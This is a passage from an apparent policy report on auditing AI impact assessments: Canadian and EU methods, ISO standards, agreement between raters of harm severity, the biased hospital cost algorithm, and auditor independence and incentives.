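Canada has a good procedure for catching discrepancies in an existing impact assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, peer reviewers first compare the assessment's answers with the available documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department should supply descriptions of the model, test results, evidence of bias testing, privacy assessments and a summary of consultation feedback. It must also publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches.

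The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also treats payment for a review, or a professional relationship with the department, as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. This guidance is stricter than only requiring a reviewer who didn't build the system.

Peer review is compulsory only from level 2, and the department's own answers determine the level. A department that wrongly scores itself at level 1 avoids the review most likely to find the mistake. The employment insurance system probably does belong at level 1, since it is about 14 points below level 2 on the current scale. Even so, no independent reviewer had to look at the 90% figure. A low level is a reason for an outside auditor to check the answers more carefully, because probably nobody else has.

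The auditor should also complete the current form. It covers topics missing from the department's published answers, including whether people could exploit the system, how the algorithm uses protected characteristics, and how well the system performs for people with different identities.

### A separate level for each right

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out the European method. The note is for researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI, and for the ethics experts who review their proposals. It is advisory. According to its legal notice, it "does not constitute official EU guidance" and can't create new obligations. It may still affect applicants in practice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that, under the note's checklist, reviewers should ask for a rights assessment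 if a proposal doesn't have one.

The assessor rates each right that the system could affect as low, medium, high or very high risk. The rating depends on four factors: how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be, and how hard it would be to overcome. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) and Mantelero had developed a closely related model with a network of data protection officers, DPD en Xarxa. The tables in DPD en Xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* show how the factors fit together:

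1. Probability and exposure (the number of people the harm could reach) give the likelihood.
2. Gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm give the severity.
3. Likelihood and severity give the overall risk to that right.
4. The assessor chooses safeguards and works out the risk that remains.

The shop chain could fill in part of the assessment for its CV-screening tool like this, with illustrative ratings:

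| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Risk after a recruiter rereads CVs with career breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Protection of personal data | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

Rereading helps women whom the tool wrongly rejected, which lowers the risk of discrimination, but it doesn't stop the tool from inferring an illness from a gap in dates, so the risk to personal data is unchanged. Under Canada's rules, a safeguard against discrimination could still help a project reach the 80% cut-off, which would take 15% off its whole score, including the points for personal data.

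Assessors don't assign a numerical score or average the levels across rights, so a single "very high" rating isn't hidden by several "low" ones. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already argued against averaging and criticised Canada's scoring.

The method avoids one kind of averaging, but it can still average across groups because it gives non-discrimination a single level for all applicants. If the tool is bad for applicants with disabilities and fine for everyone else, the small number of people affected could lower the likelihood rating, and with it the risk rating. The chain would need a separate row for each group to prevent this. One harm can also affect several rights, so three "high" ratings may all describe the same missed interview.

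Separate levels also make it harder to decide what to do. Canada's total determines a set of duties, but if an assessor rates two rights "high" and six "low", somebody still has to decide whether the project can go ahead. That is arguably how it should be, but an auditor can't check that decision unless the organisation has written down who made it and why.

There is more evidence that public bodies approve of the Catalan model than that it finds harms. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) reports four use cases, in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare services, and lists adopters including the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities. As an award application, it naturally presents the model in a good light. A fairer test would have two teams assess the same system separately and see which harms each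 missed.

APDCAT released free software for the model in October 2026. Users rate four risk indicators for each right, add safeguards and get a recalculated residual risk, which they can export as a PDF or Word file (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Users can also change earlier steps, so an auditor should ask for saved versions as well as the final report. If a rating fell from "high" to "medium" the day before launch, the auditor would want to know what new evidence supported the change.

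### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public employment agency would have to do one for its hiring tool, but a privately owned shop chain using the same tool normally wouldn't, even though the Act classes such tools as high-risk.

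The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Older guides may give August 2026, which was the start date before the EU postponed the duty.

Under Article 27, the organisation has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
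- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The Article doesn't require ratings or set a maximum level of risk. An organisation could use Mantelero's four levels to think through the second item, but doing so wouldn't prove that it had complied.

The organisation must do the assessment before it first uses the system, update it when something relevant changes, and notify the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, of the results. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, open for comment until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to use the final version. Until that is published, an auditor can use the draft to prepare, but its wording may change.

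Article 27 of the EU AI Act lets an organisation rely, in similar cases, on an assessment that it or the system's provider has already done. Whether cases are similar depends partly on how each organisation uses the system, because the same CV-scoring tool does more serious harm at a shop chain that leaves low-scoring CVs unread than at one whose recruiters read them all. An auditor should therefore compare these uses before accepting an existing assessment.

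If the organisation has already done a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, the rights assessment only has to complement it. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may contain little about other rights. According to Rijo, Mantelero's note contains this criticism of existing practice. The EU's fundamental rights agency reached a similar view in FRA (2025), finding that existing assessments were fragmented and concentrated on data protection, technical matters and discrimination, according to BioDiritto's summary.

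The Catalan template that combines the two assessments devotes about 40 of its 64 pages to data protection and only the last five to fundamental rights. Those five pages contain compact rating tables, so the page count exaggerates the imbalance. Still, an auditor who receives a long combined assessment should check how much of it concerns anything other than data protection.

A longer form wouldn't necessarily help. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the assessment to a checklist is tempting and dangerous. The Canadian example shows what can happen when people have to fill in many boxes. The department answered each question, but it repeated paragraphs and hardly discussed the people who might lose money.

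### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies may also show an auditor a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must carry out these assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes, keep records of the results, and consider them when managing risk.

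ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on such an assessment, including when to do it, whom to consider and what to write down. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so companies can't get certified against it. Neither standard prescribes a severity scale or sets a limit on acceptable harm.

A certification auditor inspects the management system. They read the company's procedure, check that it covers what the standard requires, interview the people responsible, and look at records for a sample of systems to see whether staff followed the procedure. They don't normally repeat the bias tests or rate each harm again.

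If the vendor of the CV tool has a certificate, the shop chain's auditor can take it as some evidence that the vendor assesses its products regularly. The auditor should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the tool. The auditor should then ask for the assessment of the tool itself, because a vendor could follow its procedure perfectly and still rate a missed interview as trivial.

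### What to reuse, recheck and add

An auditor may reuse descriptions of the system, its data and its users if they match the version in use. The auditor may also reuse test results that can be traced to the original data. Even a poor assessment has some value as a record of what the organisation knew. The Canadian department wrote down that its model could deny people a higher benefit, so it couldn't later claim that nobody had foreseen this.

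The auditor must recheck any answer the organisation had an interest in giving, and any safeguard that exists only on paper. Auditors rarely have time to check every answer, so it makes sense to start with those that could change the impact level or hide a serious harm. In the employment insurance assessment, no single answer is likely to change the level, but the one on economic interests could hide thousands of underpayments.

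An auditor should recheck the assessment's level under the scheme that produced it rather than convert it into another scheme's rating. Canada's level 1 means that a project scored few points in total, and it determines the project's paperwork duties. "Low" in the European method describes the risk to one right, so a level 1 rating doesn't show that the risk to any particular right is low.

The auditor usually has to add a harm assessment that draws on evidence from people who have experienced the system. For the employment insurance system, the first harm listed would be that a claimant is owed more money and never receives it. To rate its severity, the auditor would need to know how much people typically lose and how the loss affects someone without a job. To rate its likelihood, the auditor could ask officers to recalculate a random sample of closed cases.

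If an auditor recalculates 400 cases and finds 12 underpayments (3%), the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. For a department that had closed 100,000 cases, that would mean about 1,700 to 5,200 people are owed money. The auditor should also look at who the 12 people are. If nine of them had seasonal jobs, the sample would be too small to establish whether seasonal workers are underpaid more often, but the auditor would have good reason to draw a second sample from seasonal workers and give them their own entry.

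## Do different assessors give the same harm the same score?

Different assessors often give the same harm different scores. Several research teams have asked people to rate the same harms separately, and in some of these exercises the severity ratings agreed only slightly better than chance. Such differences can change an assessor's priorities. The shop chain gave a missed interview a severity of 5, which led to a risk priority number of 500. With the other scores unchanged, a severity of 3 would have led to 300 and a severity of 7 to 700.

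### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who rate the same item independently agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but people who rated at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors sort 100 harms into "serious" and "minor", and each calls half of them serious. They would agree on about 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 60%:

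kappa = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values from 0 to 0.20 "slight" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For ordinal scales they often use a weighted kappa, which counts scores of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2.

Two other measures are common. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and compares their disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

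These measures can be low even when the raw percentage is high. Suppose each assessor calls only five of the 100 harms serious, and the two sets of five don't overlap. The assessors agree on 90 harms, but chance agreement is 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so kappa is about −0.05. Such a low value seems fair, since they don't agree on a single serious harm. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a language model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues matched experts' verdicts of "harmful" or "not harmful" about 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

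Measured agreement also depends on the coefficient used. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), agreement on some models' outputs was high by one coefficient and low by alpha, because the raters often differed by one level but rarely by more. An auditor should therefore ask for the ratings as well as the coefficient.

### Three rating exercises

*Farsight*, which describes a tool that helps developers think of harms, used seven raters to judge whether the harms people listed were likely and severe. All seven had experience in responsible AI, and four were co-authors. Three randomly chosen raters scored each of the 895 unique harms, using four-point scales to show how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would severely affect the person named.

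The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, though a caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10. Both pairs of values count as slight agreement. For severity, the kappas between pairs of raters ranged from −0.23 to 0.31.

The paper prints the individual ratings for 84 of the harms. The three raters agreed on severity for only nine of these, and for ten others one rater chose the lowest score and another the highest. In one of those ten, which is close to the shop chain's problem, a personnel department screens job applicants for toxic behaviour and unfairly rejects some of them because of the software's labels. The raters scored the severity of this harm as 1, 3 and 4.

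Expertise in the subject doesn't necessarily make assessors agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a written description of every level on each five-point scale and a 90-minute training session. For severity of harm, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.186, so less than a fifth of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.001, which is about the level of agreement expected by chance.

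Averaging several people's ratings gives a more reliable number. If r is the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three psychiatrists this gives about 0.41, in line with the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take 14 similar psychiatrists, which few auditors could afford for one scale.

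The disagreement also had a pattern. In interviews, the first psychiatrist described asking first whether an answer could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third about whether it suited people from different cultures. The third also wanted chatbots to state explicitly that they were AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2 for how well they explained their limits. Of the 170 answers that the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third gave 163 a 2, which random error wouldn't produce.

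However, a 5 on the printed severity scale means no foreseeable harm, and the three psychiatrists' averages were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73. They rated most answers as fairly harmless, and when items are that similar, small differences between raters are enough to make reliability low. The paper also treats the third psychiatrist's high average as a sign of seeing more harm, although on the printed scale it would mean seeing less. This doesn't affect the reliability figures, but it weakens the paper's claim that this psychiatrist was consistently strict.

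Raters agreed more when the question was narrower. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wanted to count particular kinds of incident, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. Raters read incident records and decided whether each involved the specified subject and the specified harm. The average kappa between people for whether an incident matched both was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. For the specified harm alone, it was 0.80 and 0.87 respectively.

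Only three people rated the first topic and only four rated the second. They also rated severity, but Mengesha and colleagues report no agreement figure for it. The results suggest that people can agree on whether a defined harm occurred, but they don't show whether people would agree on how severe it was.

### Why the results differ so much

Three other studies add to this range of results. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents for ten types of harm each. *DisaBench* (2026) had people rate prompts designed to test how language models treat disability. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters judged how harmful the models' outputs were.

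| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Farsight* | Severity of imagined harms | Weighted kappa 0.09 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of harm if a user followed a chatbot's answer | Intraclass correlation 0.186 |
| MIT | Severity of harm in reported incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| *DisaBench* | Severity of prompts about disability | Alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a defined question | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
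| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Harmfulness of outputs in front of the rater | Alpha 0.799 |

The measures aren't interchangeable, and the studies used different raters and scales, so the exact order means little. Still, raters seem to agree more when they judge something they can see than when they have to imagine what happens next.

Vague scales probably explain part of this. The Farsight raters had to decide for themselves what "severely" meant. The four DisaBench raters ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order of severity (a correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

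Assessors may also disagree because context is missing. One psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that raters have to picture who receives an answer, but "I might imagine a different person than you do." For the chain's entry on missed interviews, one assessor might picture a student who wants weekend work and choose a 3, while another pictures a parent with no other income and chooses a 7. Each score could be right for the person that assessor pictured.

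Better scales and fuller descriptions won't settle disagreements about values. DisaBench's raters agreed least about whether a model's answers showed pity (kappa 0.09) or erased disabled people (0.18), and most about physical harm and stereotyping. Whether a rater considers pity harmful depends partly on how they think disabled people should be treated.

An auditor can often find out why assessors scored a harm differently by asking for their reasons. If their scores converge once they picture the same applicant, the entry lacked context. If they agree that the applicant would lose four months' pay but still give different scores, they either read the scale differently or disagree about how much that loss matters.

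Raters may also fail to distinguish severity from likelihood. The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.914, so they seem to have formed one overall impression and recorded it on both scales. Multiplying two such ratings gives roughly the square of a single judgment.

### Language models as raters

Language models are cheap enough to rate thousands of harms, and on some tests they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In MIT's pilot, the two experts' weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31. The experts then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint rating for each incident, and the team compared eight models' ratings with these joint ratings. Several models had a kappa above 0.31 with the joint ratings, and Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 had the highest.

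That comparison somewhat favors the models, because a joint rating reached after discussion is probably easier to match than one person's first attempt. The models did much worse at assigning incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched the human level of agreement. But the team developed those clarifications using the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

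The models also sometimes classified the same incident differently when run again. Across all of MIT's classifications, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent over three runs per incident, and Haiku 4.5 was 69%. Haiku was among the best at matching the experts on severity, so an auditor who tested only agreement with people would have missed its inconsistency.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared a model with their human raters. Its average kappa with people on whether an incident matched the whole question was 0.69 for autonomous vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, higher than the averages between people. It did worse than people at recognising the specified vehicle harm (0.51 against 0.80). They ran one model once, and in one pairing it agreed perfectly with a human rater, who they suspect had seen its labels. They call the test a sanity check, which seems right.

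Models that predict harm ratings may be least useful when people disagree about a harm, which is when assessors most need help. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* describes a model trained in 2026 to predict people's average ratings of severity, magnitude and plausibility. It was less accurate when people disagreed more. Even an accurate prediction of the average would not show that, say, parents and students had given very different ratings.

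The choice of language models as judges can also affect the score. *SHARP* (2026) uses three language models to judge social harms in other models' answers, and warns that its scores depend on which judges it uses. Some of the judges were also being evaluated themselves. The shop chain could sensibly use a language model as an extra rater, with a person looking again at any entry that gets an unexpected score from it.

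### Do the usual remedies work?

Describing each level is worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The psychiatrists' likelihood scale gave percentages, with a 3 meaning a 21% to 50% chance that a user would act on the harmful content, yet its reliability was 0.161, slightly lower than for severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds measurable criteria to its severity scale, and the experts in the pilot still reached only 0.31. Both results are better than Farsight's, but none of these teams had people rate the same harms with and without the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much the descriptions helped.

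The evidence on training is similarly inconclusive. Jafari and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the session may have helped even though agreement stayed poor. They doubt that more training would solve the problem, since raters who discuss their answers for long enough may just learn to conform. This worry is reasonable for questions of value, but less convincing where raters have misread the scale, which practice and discussion should be able to fix.

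Independent double rating, which an auditor can also use to check an assessment, reliably shows where people disagree. Someone then has to decide what to do about it, and the rule they choose can change the results:

- In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a second clinician rated 114 of the items on a five-level scale from no harm to death. Where the two differed, the researchers used the more severe rating. This is cautious, but it pushes scores upwards, and items with two raters get more chances of a high score than items with one.
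- In DisaBench, raters disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and answers, and a fifth rater decided them. That person labelled 57 as harmful, which is nearly half of the roughly 124 harmful labels in the final results.

Where some raters are simply stricter than others, statistics can help. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a method called Rasch measurement to study nine language models that rated hateful comments. For each step up the rating scale, the method estimates the odds that a rater chooses the higher level over the one below:

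log(odds) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the rater − threshold for that step

A strict rater here needs more evidence before calling something hateful. Once an analyst has estimated each rater's strictness, they can adjust for it when comparing comments. The same approach could correct for DisaBench's raters, who ranked the categories similarly but used different numbers. It would help little with the psychiatrist who gave 92% of the answers the same score, because those ratings hardly distinguish one answer from another. It also needs many overlapping ratings, so the chain's short list probably wouldn't be enough.

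The remaining option is to publish the spread of scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting each scale's reliability, stating each rater's outlook, and sending the most disputed items for human review. For the missed interview, the chain could write "median severity 5, range 3 to 7, five assessors", and add that the assessor who gave a 3 assumed the applicant had other work, while the one who gave a 7 assumed she supported children. A reader could then see that the entry should probably be split in two. Jafari and colleagues didn't test whether this information improves people's decisions, and a manager could still pick whichever end of the range suits them. But reporting only the median would hide a disagreement that the applicants have a strong interest in knowing about.

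### Agreement doesn't show that a score is right

Raters can agree because they all make the same mistake. If all five of the chain's assessors have secure jobs, they might all rate a missed interview as a passing annoyance. Their kappa could be high even if rejected applicants, when asked, reported losing months of pay. The Farsight raters weren't recruited from the groups that the harms would affect, so even perfect agreement among them wouldn't have established how severe those harms were.

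Language models that learned from similar data may also share mistakes. Sachdeva and Boudol found that models agreed on a scale that didn't work. On a good scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. For the question about violence, the models' steps were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mean a more violent comment. Yet the models' alpha on that question was 0.758, so an auditor who looked only at alpha would have approved the scale.

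Auditors also should not dismiss a rating because it is unusual. The Farsight researchers discuss a harm in which a wrong summary of an article damages a journalist's reputation. Its severity ratings were 1, 3 and 4, and the researchers suggest that the higher ratings may have come from someone who knew how journalists use such tools. If the chain's only assessor with experience of long unemployment gives a missed interview an 8 and the other four give it a 4, the median is 4. Before accepting that median, the auditor should ask what the fifth assessor knows that might justify the 8.

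## Can a system score well and still do serious harm?

A system can predict accurately, pass a bias test and still keep people from care they need, because these tests usually don't check whether the system is predicting the right thing. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

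*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm predicted the following year's costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than equally sick white patients, for reasons that may include transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. Accurate cost predictions therefore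 gave them lower scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a selection in which sicker Black patients just below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients just above it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how far the original selection was from treating equally sick people alike, but it doesn't predict how a redesigned model would perform. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% for the model trained to predict total cost and 26.7% for the one trained to predict chronic conditions.

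### Which audit methods would miss the fault?

Most of the usual methods would have missed it:

| Method | What the auditor would have found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | The algorithm predicts costs well | Pass |
| Comparison of predicted and actual costs by race | Patients with the same score cost about the same | Pass |
| Impact ratio | The hospital selects Black patients more often than white patients | Warning about the wrong group |
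| Documentation review | The algorithm doesn't use race, and it predicts cost, as is normal in the industry | Probably a pass |
| Check of human oversight | Doctors review patients and can enrol them | Pass on paper |
| Comparison of scores and health by race | Black patients are sicker at the same score | Fault found |

The impact ratio is the most misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Out of 10,000 patients, the hospital would select 300, of whom 53 would be Black and 247 white:

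selection rate for Black patients = 53 ÷ 1,190 = 4.45%

selection rate for white patients = 247 ÷ 8,810 = 2.80%

impact ratio for white patients = 2.80 ÷ 4.45 = 0.63

The algorithm seems to disadvantage white patients when judged by the four-fifths benchmark. In the simulation that removed the health gap, the ratio for white patients would fall to about 0.16, so an auditor relying on it would have concluded that the correction made the system much less fair. The ratio doesn't account for how sick people are, just as the shop chain's ratio doesn't account for who is qualified.

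Documentation would have shown that the model predicted cost, but it might not have revealed the problem with doing so. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use.

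Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score, the figure would have been 18.3% had it picked them at random and 26.9% had it picked those with the most predicted illness. An assessor who assumed that medical review would catch the algorithm's mistakes would have set the residual risk too low.

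A harm assessment could have caught the fault with an entry like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | Black patients with several chronic illnesses who score below the cut-off |
| Harm | A patient who needs extra care never gets an offer of it, and the illness gets worse |
| Possible cause | The algorithm predicts spending, and hospitals may spend less on Black patients who are equally sick |
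| Severity | High: uncontrolled diabetes and high blood pressure can kill |
| Likelihood | Unknown until someone compares scores with health |
| Evidence needed | Chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results at each score, by race |

The wording of the harm matters most. If the assessor had written "the algorithm overlooks a high-cost patient", the obvious test would have been to compare predicted with actual costs, and the algorithm would have passed. Writing "a patient who needs extra care" instead leads the assessor to test against patients' health. But that wording wouldn't have helped if the assessor had then used past spending to count the patients in need.

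### Does the audit start too late?

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the hospital case to argue that an audit can certify an unfair policy if it starts after an institution has chosen the system's goal. They call this risk "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check, and returns to the public with the authority of an audit, even if nobody meant to hide anything. They want every consequential audit to include a "power test" with four questions:

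- Who defined the problem, which alternatives did they consider, and what proxies did they use?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and costs?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

The best reply is that auditors can already ask these questions if they scope the audit widely enough. Raji and colleagues' internal audits begin before launch and can end with a decision to cancel. NIST, the US standards institute, also asks organisations in its AI risk framework to decide whether a system is appropriate at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that these measures exist, but point out that some are voluntary and others don't establish who may challenge a system's purpose. The EU's rights assessment, for instance, encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate".

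To answer the first question, someone would have had to write down that cost stood in for medical need. But the developer could defend that choice, because sicker patients do cost more on average, and a programme that aims partly to save money might reasonably look for expensive patients. An auditor who only wanted an explanation would probably have accepted this one.

A public criterion that requires evidence would work better, such as "the auditee has compared its target with a more direct measure of its goal, separately for each affected group". This comparison can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a test that identified the least biased of three targets in similar data from only 1,024 patients, although people still had to propose the alternative targets.

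The question about benefits is harder to settle with evidence. The patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, while those whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5%. A hospital that wants to reduce spending and a patient who wants treatment could therefore prefer different targets. An auditor can report this conflict but has no obvious authority to resolve it. The criteria can at least require a named person to choose the target and give reasons, so that a regulator or the public can object.

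Independence rules help less here, because an auditor instructed to test cost predictions will do so whether or not it is independent. Complaint channels would hardly have helped either, because a patient whom the hospital never invites into the programme receives no refusal to contest.

The shop chain's CV tool could have the same fault. It was trained on managers' past decisions, so it predicts whom managers would have chosen, not necessarily who would do the job well. The power test would expose that the tool was built to predict managers' choices, but Ragnedda and Ruiu only propose the test and report no trial of it.

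### Do the measures drift away from the harm?

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, object more generally that assessments measure "impact", a stand-in that the parties agree to use, rather than "harm", which is what people experience. An environmental assessment, for example, might estimate the pollutants in a river without measuring the illness or ruined crops that follow. Whoever chooses the stand-ins influences which harms count, and the people who suffer most tend to have the least say in that choice.

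The most serious example from Metcalf and colleagues is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. The consultants followed the accepted human rights categories and recorded an effect on the right to security, because Facebook might fail to remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment still didn't mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

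The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County has a similar gap. It predicts whether someone will report a child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Both predictions concern what people and agencies do about suspected abuse, so they can miss children whom nobody reports. They can also reproduce unfair decisions about which families to investigate.

Metcalf and colleagues call the underlying problem the "assessor's regress". An assessment is adequate if it detects the harms that matter, but assessors learn which harms matter by doing an assessment. A more detailed form doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what goes on it.

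Scored harm assessments are open to the same objection. The shop chain counts missed interviews, which stand in for lost wages and the other effects of unemployment. Even the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health. A doctor has to see a patient to record a diagnosis, and Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may have understated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia, and the differences were in the same direction. Agreement between several measures with different flaws is much better evidence than one measure alone.

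Metcalf and colleagues give the best reply themselves, which is that an impact can be constructed and still be real, and that assessors can keep bringing it closer to the harm. They think the regress ends only when a legitimate forum judges the assessment. Such a forum can question the assessor and order changes, with help from different kinds of experts and from affected communities. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how this could work. Developers would file their assessments with a government agency, which would require public consultation, make developers address harms they could reduce by changing the system, and publish parts of the documents.

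This account of who should judge an assessment is convincing, but a forum can still agree on a bad measure. Companies, non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had all used cost to find patients who needed care. A forum that included patients might have questioned this, though probably only if somebody had shown them the health data.

Widening an audit's scope helps answer this objection if the auditor asks affected people what the measures leave out. Public criteria can help too, but a criterion that names one metric gives companies a reason to improve that metric whether or not anyone is better off. Metcalf and colleagues don't think a regulator can decree a complete list of impacts. It seems safer to require the auditee to state which harm each measure stands for and whom it would miss.

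Independence rules don't address the problem directly, since an outsider can rely on the same poor measure. Complaints are more useful, because a complaint about a harm that isn't on the list is direct evidence that the assessment missed something. People also need some way to act on what they find. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue that the public should have standing in court and be able to contest both a developer's documentation and the forum's judgments.

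### Who pays the auditor?

Critics of audit-washing worry that a weak audit reassures people without protecting them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how HireVue advertised that its hiring product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the result. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although court rulings in the same period suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

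An honest auditor isn't always enough. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit whose final report, in 2020, was scathing about the company's decisions. Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations but not all of them, and nobody could force it to adopt them.

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings.

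*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, in which technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful type of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

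For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had technicians recheck a random 20% of readings. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The experiment can't show which change mattered most.

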